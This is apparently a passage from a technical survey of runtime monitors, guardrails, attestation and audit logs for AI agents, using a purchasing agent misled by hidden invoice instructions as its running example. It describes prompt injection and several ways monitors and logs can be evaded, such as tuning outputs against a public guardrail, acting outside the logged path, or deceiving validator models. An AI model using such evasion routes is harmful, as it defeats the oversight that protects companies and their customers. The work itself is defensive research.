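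Shi and colleagues compared Progent with three classifiers trained to detect hidden instructions. On AgentDojo, all three classifiers missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. Shi and colleagues suggest that such classifiers work well mainly on text similar to their training data.

Exact rules, by contrast, are reliable but may not capture what the company wants. Progent does not claim to stop attacks that use only the calls a task requires, such as the €48,000 invoice with hidden instructions. A classifier might detect the white text, so it can still be a useful additional check.

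The company can sometimes replace the guess with an exact rule about its records. In the earlier example, the hidden text led the agent to skip the search for a matching order. The monitor could search the order database itself and refuse any payment without an order for the same supplier and amount. It would have refused the €48,000 payment regardless of the invoice's wording, because nobody had ordered the goods. The agent must not be able to write to the order database, though, or the hidden text could lead it to create a matching order first.

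## Runtime assurance with a safe fallback, from aircraft to software agents

A payment monitor can just block a request, but a drone keeps moving after a monitor halts the program that steers it. Runtime assurance therefore provides a simpler controller to take over.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered a design called the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

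- The primary controller does the job, such as flying the drone to its destination. It may be a neural network that nobody has proved safe.
- The fallback controller does something simple, such as braking and hovering. Engineers have verified that it works.
- The monitor predicts what the primary controller's next command would do.
- The switch passes on either the primary controller's command or the fallback's.

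Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, state the monitor's rule exactly. They distinguish states that are allowed from states that are recoverable. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state, because it has not hit the wall, but it can no longer stop in time. Let S be a set of allowed states from which the fallback always keeps the system within S. If the system is in state x and the primary controller proposes command u, the monitor predicts the next state,

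x′ = F(x, u),

and lets the command through only if x′ is in S. Otherwise the switch passes on the fallback's command.

Runtime assurance guarantees that a system that starts in S never leaves it, whatever the primary controller does. At each step, either the monitor has checked that the next state is in S, or the fallback is in control and keeps the system there. The guarantee holds only if F predicts correctly, the monitor has the true state x, the engineers have worked out S correctly, and the monitor, switch and fallback all work on time.

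Because the proof doesn't depend on any assumption about the primary controller, a company can replace its neural network without verifying the safety mechanism again. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against using a primary controller that nobody has any confidence in.

The monitor and fallback also need protection from the software that the monitor supervises. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that runs the neural network in one virtual machine, and the monitor and fallback in another that controls the sensors and motors, so an attacker who breaks into the neural network's machine doesn't gain control of the monitor. The system can also switch to the fallback when the neural network responds too late. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

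### A drone approaching a boundary

Suppose a drone flies straight towards the edge of its permitted area at v = 10 m/s. It can brake at b = 5 m/s², and the monitor checks it every Δ = 0.2 s. To stop, the drone needs

v²/(2b) = 100/10 = 10 m.

If the neural network holds the current speed until the next check, the drone covers another vΔ = 2 m first. With d metres left, the neural network may therefore keep control only if

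d − vΔ ≥ v²/(2b), or d ≥ 12 m.

If less than 12 m remains at a check, the drone has to brake at once. A monitor that checked only whether the drone would still be inside the area 0.2 s later would not brake the drone until less than 2 m remained, far too late to stop inside it.

The threshold also depends on the command. If the neural network commands an acceleration of 5 m/s² until the next check, the drone will cover 2.1 m and reach 11 m/s. It will then need 12.1 m to stop, so the monitor must refuse the command at any distance below 14.2 m.

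Suppose the speed sensor reads 8 m/s when the drone is flying at 10 m/s. The monitor calculates a braking distance of 6.4 m and adds 1.6 m for the distance travelled during the delay, so it uses a threshold of 8 m.

| Distance left at the check | Sensor reads 10 m/s | Sensor reads 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 13 m | The neural network keeps control | The neural network keeps control |
| 11 m | The drone brakes and stops 1 m before the boundary | The neural network keeps control |
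| 9 m | | The neural network keeps control |
| 7 m | | The drone brakes, crosses the boundary at about 5.5 m/s and stops 3 m beyond it |

The monitor applied its rule correctly both times, and an attestation report would correctly identify it as the approved monitor both times. The guarantee failed because the monitor had the wrong value for x.

A further check could have caught this error, because the distance to the boundary fell by 2 m in 0.2 s, which is impossible at 8 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues describe similar checks for implausible values and for sensors that have stopped updating. Engineers can also allow for errors in advance. If they know the sensor may read up to 2 m/s too low, they can have the monitor add 2 m/s to every reading. The monitor would then have switched in time. But when the sensor correctly reads 10 m/s, the threshold would rise to 16.8 m, and the drone would have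 to brake almost 5 m earlier than necessary.

### Auto GCAS and the ASTM standard

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to F-16 fighter aircraft, with the pilot as the primary controller. It entered service in autumn 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

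The system always uses this one manoeuvre. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares that path, with a safety margin, to a stored map of the terrain. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The developers concluded from this that the system would not annoy an alert pilot if it acted within the last 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid the ground.

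Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a component it depends on has failed. Pilots can also turn it off. These exceptions make the protection less complete than the theorem might suggest, but they helped pilots accept the system. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Similarly, if a company's payment monitor often blocks genuine invoices, staff may look for ways around it.

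Switching off after a component failure makes sense when a conscious pilot can take over, but a drone with no pilot needs another safe response. Hobbs and colleagues put the reliability of Auto GCAS at 98 per cent, which increased test pilots' trust in it, but the figure doesn't measure how many crashes the system has prevented.

F3269 was ASTM's first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first version builds on Simplex and covers systems with several fallbacks, such as those for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These fallbacks can conflict. For example, a drone might have to climb to avoid a hill and turn to avoid a no-fly zone at the same moment. One experimental system deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may enter the no-fly zone. The standard gives developers criteria to work towards, but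 an aviation authority still has to approve the aircraft.

The second version of the standard also allows monitors to adjust a command instead of switching controllers. Such a monitor chooses the safe command closest to the one proposed, so the drone might slow down gradually as it nears the boundary. This approach works poorly for payments. If the company has paid €96,000 of its €100,000 daily limit and the agent requests €48,000, the closest permitted payment is €4,000, which probably wouldn't be useful.

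### Black-Box Simplex

Verifying the fallback in advance is easy for a drone that can brake and hover, but difficult for a group of aircraft that must avoid each other. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for advance verification by checking each fallback plan while the system runs.

At each step, the primary controller proposes a command. An unverified planner adds further commands that should bring the system to safety, and a decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the system would stay safe throughout and afterwards, the module stores the sequence and carries out the first command. Otherwise it continues with the last sequence that passed.

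In the drone example, the neural network outputs a command to hold 10 m/s for 0.2 s, and the planner adds "then brake and hover". At 13 m from the boundary the plan passes, because the drone will have 11 m left and needs 10 m to stop. At 11 m the same command fails, because it would leave only 9 m. The module carries out the next command in the stored plan, which is to brake, and the drone stops 1 m before the boundary. If the planner crashes or the simulation takes too long, the stored plan is still available.

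Mehmood and colleagues prove that Black-Box Simplex keeps a system safe even if the primary controller and the planner are both faulty. The proof requires a correct decision module, an accurate model of the system and a safe plan at the start. In a simulation, neural networks flew 15 F-16s across a circle. Two collided when the networks had direct control, but with Black-Box Simplex all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

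A decision module could satisfy the safety theorem by rejecting every new plan, but then the aircraft would never carry out its mission. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the primary controller stays in control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the planner and decision module never miss a safe plan.

### Synergistic Simplex

Safety engineers normally keep machine-learning outputs out of the monitor, which can make the monitor overcautious. In Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars, a simple laser-based detector brakes the car if the neural network misses an obstacle. The detector cannot recognise lanes, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets this safety layer use the neural network's lane detection.

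They allow the safety layer to use a machine-learning output only if it is independent of the function that the safety layer protects. Lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent if neither uses the other's results. The safety layer may not use the output of an earlier step that feeds the obstacle detector, such as image processing, because one fault there could make both the neural network and the safety layer miss the same obstacle.

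Bansal and colleagues claim that their design adds no new ways to fail, but their own formula suggests otherwise. Suppose the neural network misses a parked car and also wrongly places the lane boundary, so that the car appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, whereas Synergistic Simplex might only ease off the accelerator. When both functions fail, the probability of a system failure rises from f₁ to

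f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁).

Here f₁ is the probability that the lane error causes a failure directly, f₂ is the probability that the missed obstacle causes one if the safety layer fails to act, and f₃ is the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues reply, correctly, that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails, but the older design would still have stopped the car in this example.

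Each design ran ten times per scenario in a driving simulator. With an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, the neural network crashed every time when it drove alone, and both safety designs always stopped the car. With an obstacle in the next lane, the new design completed the route in seven runs and Perception Simplex in one. In another simulator, a link reported the obstacle to the driving software so that it could plan a new route before the safety layer braked, and the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. All these results assume working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection.

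The independence condition is also why the payment monitor should search for a matching order itself. If it relied on the agent's claim that one exists, hidden text that misled the agent would also mislead the monitor.

### What a software agent would need

A monitor can apply the Simplex rule to a software agent only if it has a model of the state, a boundary it can measure, and a fallback that is safe to switch to from the current state.

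In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. They argue that such systems need an explicit description of nearby objects and how they relate to each other, because safety rules refer to things like pedestrians and distances, not pixels. This description is uncertain when the sensors are noisy or the surroundings unfamiliar, so they want components to report "unknown" instead of guessing.

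For payments, part of the state is easier to measure than a drone's speed, because the monitor can read today's total exactly from its own records. Other parts come from records that may be wrong, such as the register in which a fraudster changed the supplier's account number. As with the faulty speed reading, the monitor then applies its rule correctly to false information.

A program can measure how close an agent is to a limit of €100,000 a day, but it cannot calculate how close an email comes to breaking the rule "Do not damage the relationship with the supplier."

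Holding a payment is usually a safe fallback. The company can pay the next day, and the agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can wait indefinitely. But if an insurance premium is due today, for example, a delay could leave the company without cover.

Stopping can be much worse for an agent that changes a database. Suppose the company asks an agent to move 10,000 supplier records to a new format. The monitor halts it after 6,000, leaving the database partly converted, which nobody planned for. The payment program already reads only the new records, so it can no longer find the other 4,000 suppliers.

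The company could instead apply the recoverable-state rule to each step. Copying a record is acceptable while the old one still exists, because a simple program can delete the copies and direct the payment program back to the old records. Deleting the old records removes this fallback, so the monitor should allow it only after checking that the new set is complete or that the company has a backup it can restore. Many databases can also carry out a group of changes as a single transaction, so either all take effect or none do. None of these measures can undo effects outside the database, such as emails the agent may have sent to 6,000 suppliers about the change.

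### Asking several models to judge

Some dangers are hard to express as a measurable boundary. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space. It finds a directory called "active" on a backup disk, assumes it holds backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which are the database's only usable backups. The agent has permission to delete files, and the command is valid.

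Semantic Quorum Assurance has other AI models, called validators, judge such a proposal before the change is made. The agent submits the change it wants to make, with the evidence it used. Two, four or seven validators review it, depending on the risk. They belong to different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and none of them can make changes. They sign their votes, which the system weights by past reliability, and validators in critical roles can veto the change. A separate program, the gate, carries out the change only if the required votes are present and valid.

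If every change has to pass through the gate, the system can guarantee that the validators voted, but not that they were right. He and Yu compare their system with Simplex but state that their system's judgement of safety is probabilistic.

The main test used 370 invented scenarios in cloud and database administration, 120 unsafe and 250 safe, drawn from a set of 500. Each scenario was run five times.

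| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several validators using the same model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3 per cent is about two approvals in 600 trials, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 0.8 per cent. The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, which would be acceptable for most invoices.

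The low error rate depends on the validators making different mistakes. If two validators each miss 10 per cent of unsafe changes, both will miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they always miss the same changes. When He and Yu simulated validators whose failures were fully correlated, the system approved 8.4 per cent of unsafe changes. The comparison with several copies of one model probably exaggerates the benefit of diversity, because that model was small and fast, whereas the mixed panels could include stronger ones.

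Both researchers work for OpenKedge.io and built the system on OpenKedge's framework. They wrote the scenarios and checked the labels themselves, and did not test financial transactions. The dangers they list are mistakes, such as deleting the only backup, and do not include messages written to deceive the validators. An attacker could hide such a message in the evidence the validators read, and He and Yu accept that this risk remains. By contrast, if its assumptions hold, the drone's guarantee covers even the worst command the neural network could give.

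When the validators reject a change, the gate leaves everything as it is. This is a safe fallback only if the current state is safe. During a server failure, delaying a necessary repair can do more harm than a risky change, so He and Yu recommend an emergency route that lets people override the system, with strong authentication and a record of each use.

The result for fixed rules is also weak evidence of how well a Simplex-style monitor would perform, because the rules in the test could examine only the request and its labels, not the state of the system. A monitor with access to that state could refuse to delete a backup unless the company has another one that it has successfully restored in a test. This check would have prevented the deletion in He and Yu's example, however the agent interpreted "active".

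## Proving that a check was applied to a particular action

A company can run a monitor purely for its own protection, but the bank sees only the payment request and cannot tell whether a monitor examined it. If the monitor runs in a TEE and commits to its input and output as described earlier, an attestation report can link the monitor's code to that one request. Jin and colleagues built such a system and called it proof-of-guardrail.

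### A public guardrail around a private agent

Their tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with many kinds of tools and answers people on messaging services. It ran in an AWS Nitro Enclave, with GPT-5.1 as its language model. The enclave's measured program does not include the developer's private agent. When the enclave starts, this program restricts network access and sets up a small server between the agent and the model. OpenClaw has no other model available, so every prompt, tool call and answer goes through this server, which applies the guardrail.

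In the invoice example, the server would receive the model's request to pay €48,000, check it against the policy and commit to it. The bank could then require a valid report with every payment from the company's account. An agent with the bank password could not avoid the check by using the website, because a request sent that way would arrive without a report. The bank would in effect enforce complete mediation, though only for its own accounts.

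In the tampering tests mentioned earlier, verification caught a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 trials, a changed byte of the report in all 100 trials, and a changed answer in all 100 trials. These results show that the system computes and compares its hashes correctly, but not how well it would resist an attacker looking for a flaw in the measured program.

Jin and colleagues ran two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, and Loki is a fact-checker that picks out the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence.

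| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Answer to a chat message | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Answer to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing the report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. A chat answer with a safety check took about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. Times varied widely between answers, so the percentages are rough.

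The enclave needed a server costing $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. That is 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw, which costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. The enclave needs a larger machine mainly because it has to keep its whole system in memory. A company that already rents a large server would see a smaller increase.

### Unsafe answers with valid proofs

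In the same tests, Llama Guard recognised 54 per cent of the unsafe examples. About 46 of every 100 unsafe answers would therefore pass, each with a valid proof, because the guardrail had examined it. Loki did better, but would still pass about 19 of every 100 false answers. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

A dishonest developer can deliberately look for errors in the guardrail. The guardrail has to be public so that users can compute its measurement, which means the developer can try different wordings on a private copy until one passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers this way while presenting valid proofs. They suggest that users insist on guardrails that the research community regards as best practice. That would lower the error rate, but developers could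 still test wordings on the better guardrail. The payment monitor is less vulnerable to this because it applies an exact rule.

The proof also covers only part of the guardrail, because Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The measured program sent each text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an external service, and acted on the reply, so the user has to trust that OpenRouter returned Llama Guard's verdict.

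In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it and offers an attestation report. The hash in that report covers the answer but not the question. A dishonest developer could therefore ask the agent in the enclave, "Should I keep my tax records?" and pass on the attested answer, "Yes, all of them", to someone who had asked which of five tokens to buy. The full design prevents this by including the question in the hash.

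### Checks without a proof

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a much faster check for agents that receive requests from other organisations. Just before the agent's model runs, a monitor compares the model, a selected tool and a hash of the agent's instructions with the approved versions. The comparison runs in the same process as the agent, and its result is unsigned. It takes 0.2 microseconds without the hash of the instructions. All of ATI's checks on a request, including those on the sender's identity and permissions, take about 174 microseconds, compared with 98 milliseconds for the enclave's report alone.

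Nguyen and Husain tested ATI on 14 kinds of attack in a simulated group of organisations, using five language models. Without ATI, the agents never stopped an attack that swapped the model, because the substitute did the job, and they stopped 27 per cent of attacks that altered the instructions. ATI's comparison stopped every attack of both kinds. Across all 14 kinds, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43 to 84 per cent. Some of those figures are inferred from the design, but the rise was similar, from 40 to 80 per cent, for the 11 kinds they measured at every stage. The share of prompt injection attacks stopped hardly changed, at 51 and 52 per cent.

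ATI can therefore help a company that trusts its own machines, but it gives the bank no evidence to check, because anyone who controls the machine can remove the comparison and claim that the agent passed. Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package, different from the version they tested, in which the calling agent's machine sends a signed report to the other organisation. They acknowledge that the package cannot detect a false report from a compromised machine. The slower TEE report is worth the extra time when the recipient has to consider that possibility, as the bank does.

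### Linking the approval, the action and the record

A report on one request doesn't cover what happened before or after it. A developer could show a customer nine valid reports and say nothing about a tenth answer that never went through the guardrail. Rhodes and Kang try to cover a whole task with a single record, which they call a proof of execution.

Their design separates four jobs. The agent proposes actions, a gateway allows or refuses them, an effector carries them out, and a recorder signs an entry for each event. Every task starts from a "contract", which here means a machine-readable statement of the principal, the permitted actions, the policy and the period of validity. For the €48,000 invoice, the record would contain the gateway's approval of the task, its decision to allow the payment, and the effector's entry for the payment itself. A separate program then checks that:

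- the gateway approved the task under a contract that was in force;
- every action refers to a gateway decision that allowed it;
- no action follows from a refused request;
- nobody has changed or reordered the entries;
- the recorded model version, policy, tools and inputs match the hashes in the entries.

If all five conditions hold, the gateway signs a certificate for the task. An auditor can also rerun the task from the saved inputs and compare the results, provided the record includes every input the agent used.

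Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on the probability that the checks accept a record although the system broke one of its guarantees, for instance by acting without permission. In simplified form,

P(wrong acceptance) ≤ P(broken cryptography) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃,

where ε₁ is the probability that an action leaves no entry, ε₂ that the agent uses an undeclared input, and ε₃ that the recorder's clock goes wrong. With sound cryptography, the first term is negligible. The others depend on how the company runs the system, and the proof gives no values for them. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent will find an old copy of the bank password and pay without an entry, the limit is at least 1 per cent.

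To keep ε₁ small, the effector must be the sole holder of the bank credentials, as discussed earlier, and must obtain the recorder's signature before it pays. No payment through the effector can then go unrecorded. But an entry can exist without a payment, because the recorder signs first. If the connection to the bank drops just after the recorder signs, the record will list €48,000 that the bank never transferred.

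In a prototype on one computer, keeping the record added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. This increased the time for a single action by 65.9 per cent, from a base of 4.1 milliseconds, but the time for a batch of 50 parallel actions by only 4.4 per cent. The delay would be negligible compared with a call to a language model, which usually takes seconds. A typical record of eight events was 1.1 kilobytes when compressed, not counting the saved inputs.

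Rhodes and Kang also altered records and inserted actions that had bypassed the gateway, running 10,000 trials for each class of attack. The checks rejected every attack and accepted every unaltered record. Rhodes and Kang note that this result follows from how they built the checks and does not measure security. The checks could find the bypassing actions only because those actions appeared in the record, and a real attacker would try to leave no entry.

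The prototype does not use a TEE, so the bank would have to trust the company's gateway and recorder. The company could run both in TEEs and let the bank verify the software inside. Even then, the certificate would show only that the agent kept to its contract. Rhodes and Kang point out that if the contract permits harmful actions, the record of those actions will still be valid.

### Watching the agent from the operating system

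AEGIS, the system for computing clusters in *Attestation is All You Need*, runs a small program in the core of each machine's operating system. The program detects when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to a network address, sends data or starts another program, whether or not the agent sends its requests through a gateway. If the purchasing agent connected directly to the bank's website, AEGIS would detect the connection.

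Every second, a collector on the machine signs a summary of these observations and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier compares the summary with a signed profile of the files, addresses, tools and amounts of data that the job requires. The profile is valid only for that job's number in the cluster's scheduling system, so an attacker cannot swap in a more permissive one. The verifier also compares agents with each other, and treats it as a possible secret channel if one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, block its access to shared files, suspend it, or end the job and withdraw its credentials.

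On a real machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in each of three trials. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval. Shortening the interval to 100 milliseconds reduced the delay to 50 milliseconds, and lengthening it to 10 seconds raised the delay to 5 seconds. With the one-second interval, the agent had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, which is a tiny part of a scientific dataset but more than enough for a password. A payment request would also have left by then, so AEGIS cannot replace a monitor that checks payments in advance.

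AEGIS raised no alarm during 42 harmless actions, but with so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent. The verifier used less than 0.06 per cent of the processor's time, though continuous file reading was 28 per cent slower in a stress test.

Ordinary software signs the summaries, and the design assumes that the operating system's core and the collector work as intended. A cluster's owner can accept that assumption more easily than an outsider can. AEGIS also cannot detect a violation that the profile does not rule out. Users can have a language model draft the profile from a task description, but the developers say people should review it where the stakes are high.

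### Logs that expose changes

Proof of execution, AEGIS and ATI all keep a hash-chained log, which links its entries the way a launch measurement links pages of memory. If a clerk later changes €48,000 to €4,800 in the third entry, that entry's hash and every hash after it change, so the log's signatures no longer match.

In Nguyen and Husain's test, verification caught changed entries and forged signatures but not entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Someone with the signing key could also rewrite the entire log. The company can guard against both by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider, who can later compare it with the log. For agents, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a system that publishes such hashes on a blockchain.

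A transparency log goes further by letting outsiders check the log without reading all of it. Browser makers and certificate issuers already use such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. The operator hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. With four entries whose hashes are a, b, c and d, the final value is

root = Hash(Hash(a, b), Hash(c, d)).

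To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies d and Hash(a, b). Anyone who has the entry can then compute c and the root. These proofs stay short as the log grows. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the technique to agents' actions, cites a design whose proofs take only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's entries unchanged. Independent witnesses can sign each root, which makes it hard for the operator to show different versions of the log to different people.

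### Actions that never reached the log

All these methods protect only entries that exist. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals because the system cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that stronger signatures or hashes cannot provide that guarantee.

The argument compares two possible histories. In one, the purchasing agent pays the invoice once and logs the payment. In the other, it also pays €48,000 through the bank's website without logging that second payment. The company's log is identical in both cases, with the same hashes and valid signatures. Any procedure that reads only this log must give the same result in both, so it cannot establish that the agent made only one payment. To tell the histories apart, an auditor needs a record that the company does not write, such as the bank's.

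Zhao cites a small experiment by another research group that fits this result. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the records of the software running an agent. The software's own hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

The proof also shows that refuting a claim can be easier than confirming it. One authentic record of a payment to an unregistered supplier refutes the claim that the agent paid only registered suppliers. To confirm the claim, the auditor has to rule out unrecorded payments to unregistered suppliers. Auditors do this by comparing two records in both directions. They check that every payment in the agent's log appears in the bank's records, which shows that the payment happened, and that every payment in the bank's records appears in the agent's log, which shows that the log is complete.

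A discrepancy between records does not always show who acted. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm's agent may send documents to outsiders only with prior approval. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, someone may have removed the entry, or an employee may have used the account. Zhao therefore classes the fourth email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

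### Receipts from the other side

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that every service an agent calls, such as a bank, should sign a receipt for what it received. Figuera argues that neither the agent nor the company operating it should be the only source of evidence about the agent's conduct. An attacker or bug that corrupts the agent can also corrupt its log, but can't sign a receipt with the bank's key.

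In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent presents a signed access token that contains its owner's encryption key. The bank carries out or refuses the payment, then writes a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt so only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a transparency log. The owner can later search for all receipts belonging to that token. If someone steals the bank's signing key, owners judge a receipt's age by when the log accepted it, because the thief can put any date in the receipt.

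The company's own records include the monitor's log, which shows that the monitor approved the request, and the effector's entry, which shows that the effector was about to send it. Neither shows that the bank received it. A receipt from the bank marked "success" shows that the bank received the request and claims to have acted on it. The receipt does not prove that the money reached the supplier, because another bank may reject the transfer later. A receipt from the supplier could provide evidence that the money arrived.

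On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking it took about 0.28. Figuera did not measure how long it takes to send a receipt to a public log, but a service can send it after answering the agent.

The scheme also has gaps, which Figuera acknowledges. An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, just like an agent that did nothing. A service can collude with the agent's operator by signing a false receipt. The log's operator can return only ten of twenty receipts, each with a valid proof that it is in the log. Owners can reduce this last risk by downloading the whole log or by having services publish to several independent logs. The most immediate obstacle is that no service has adopted Sello, and services have little reason to do so unless customers or regulators demand it.

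Sello also depends on the access token. If the purchasing agent logs in to the bank's website with a password, it presents no token, so the bank has no key with which to encrypt a receipt. An ordinary bank statement would still list the payment:

| Event | Company's hash-chained log | Sello receipt | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk changes an old log entry from €48,000 to €4,800 | The hashes no longer match | It does not match the altered entry | €48,000 |
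| The agent pays again through the website with a password | No second entry | No second receipt | A second payment |
| The bank refuses a payment that the monitor approved | An approved request | "Denied" | No payment |

The company can therefore check whether its agent's log is complete by comparing it with the statements for all its accounts, without waiting for a new protocol. But if the agent and the accounts staff use the same login, the statements do not show which of them made an unexplained payment, which is the same problem as with Zhao's fourth email. Giving the agent its own login would help, as long as no one else can use it.

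## Evidence about outside facts and permission for a single action

A bank statement shows an improper payment only after the money has gone. To refuse the payment beforehand, a monitor often needs facts from outside its own machine. The supplier's bank has a record of who owns the account, and the warehouse has a record of what arrived. For other agents, the monitor may need to know whether a doctor's licence is valid or whether a new version of a program passed its tests.

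Salfeld-Nebgen models his approach to such cases on existing institutions. In the United States, a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for interactions with other medicines, and the doctor's valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, each from a separate source. The institutions require this evidence when the doctor acts, but they do not supervise the doctor's reasoning.

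### How the agent collects signed facts

In Salfeld-Nebgen's model, the agent can plan as it likes, but it has no power to carry out high-risk actions. A separate program, the hub, controls them. An action goes through five steps:

1. The agent declares which action it intends. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the statements it needs.
2. The agent contacts the source of each statement. The source checks one condition and signs its finding, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
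3. The agent gives the statements to the hub. The hub checks each signature against a public key it already has, and rejects the request if a statement is missing, has expired or carries a different identifier.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the facts in the statements. It refuses the action unless the policy allows it.
5. If the policy allows the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrowly limited token for it, and records the decision in a log.

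The agent only delivers the sources' signed statements. It can fail to fetch a statement, but it cannot forge one because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys. It also can't reuse a statement from an earlier request because the identifier would not match.

Suppose the hub lets the purchasing agent pay €48,000 only if the order database confirms a matching order, the warehouse system confirms delivery, and the supplier's bank confirms that the account belongs to the supplier. The hub would then refuse the invoice with hidden instructions, as would a monitor that searched the order database. The hub would also refuse to pay the account that the fraudster had put on the register, because the supplier's bank would not confirm it.

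With signed statements, the hub can use facts that other organisations hold, and an auditor can later verify the signatures and repeat the decision. If a condition requires a calculation, such as the dose of a drug, the agent may run approved code itself and submit an attestation report or a zero-knowledge proof. The hub then uses only the verified result.

### Putting a new program version into use

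Salfeld-Nebgen's main example is an agent that has written a new feature and wants to put it into live use. The hub needs statements from three systems:

| Source | Conditions in the policy |
|---|---|
| Test system | The tests passed, and they covered at least 80 per cent of the code |
| Code-review system | At least two reviewers approved the change, and no comments are unresolved |
| Security scanner | It found no critical and no high-severity vulnerabilities |

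In the example, the tests covered 94.2 per cent of the code. If two reviewers approved the change but one comment remained open, even a trivial one, the hub would refuse. The agent would have to resolve the comment and get a new statement from the code-review system.

In the published example, the test system's statement gives the result and the coverage, but not which version of the code was tested. If the agent changed a line after the tests, the hub could release untested code. To prevent this, the declared intent or each statement would have to include a hash of the exact version, but the example shows no such hash in either place.

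Policies can also refer to earlier actions. When the hub completes an action, it issues a signed receipt that can serve as evidence for the next action. In Salfeld-Nebgen's second example, a medical agent can prescribe for a patient who has moved from another clinic only if the hub has a receipt showing that that clinic's records were released.

### False, outdated and misused facts

The hub relies on its sources to be honest and competent. If a clerk enters a fictitious order, the order database will sign a statement confirming it. Requiring several statements helps only if no single error or fraud can affect them all. If the warehouse system copies its list of deliveries from the order database, both will confirm the clerk's entry, and the hub will have two valid signatures for the same false claim. An attacker who steals a source's key can sign anything in its name.

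A true statement can also become false before the agent acts. The expiry time limits this risk. If suppliers change their bank accounts at random, once every τ days on average, the probability that an account changes within w days of the bank's statement is

1 − e^(−w/τ).

If a fact changes every two years and statements are valid for 30 days, this is about 4 per cent. If statements are valid for five minutes, it is about 1 in 210,000. The formula does not work for deliberate changes, since a clerk who knows the expiry time can cancel an order just after the database has confirmed it. For facts that can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a very short validity period or a second check immediately before the action.

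The hub also cannot find out what the principal wanted. Suppose the finance director asks the agent to pay a supplier's March invoice, and the agent declares a payment of the April invoice instead. Both invoices are genuine and the company has received both deliveries, so the hub pays the wrong one. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to a doctor who orders a valid prescription for an illegitimate purpose.

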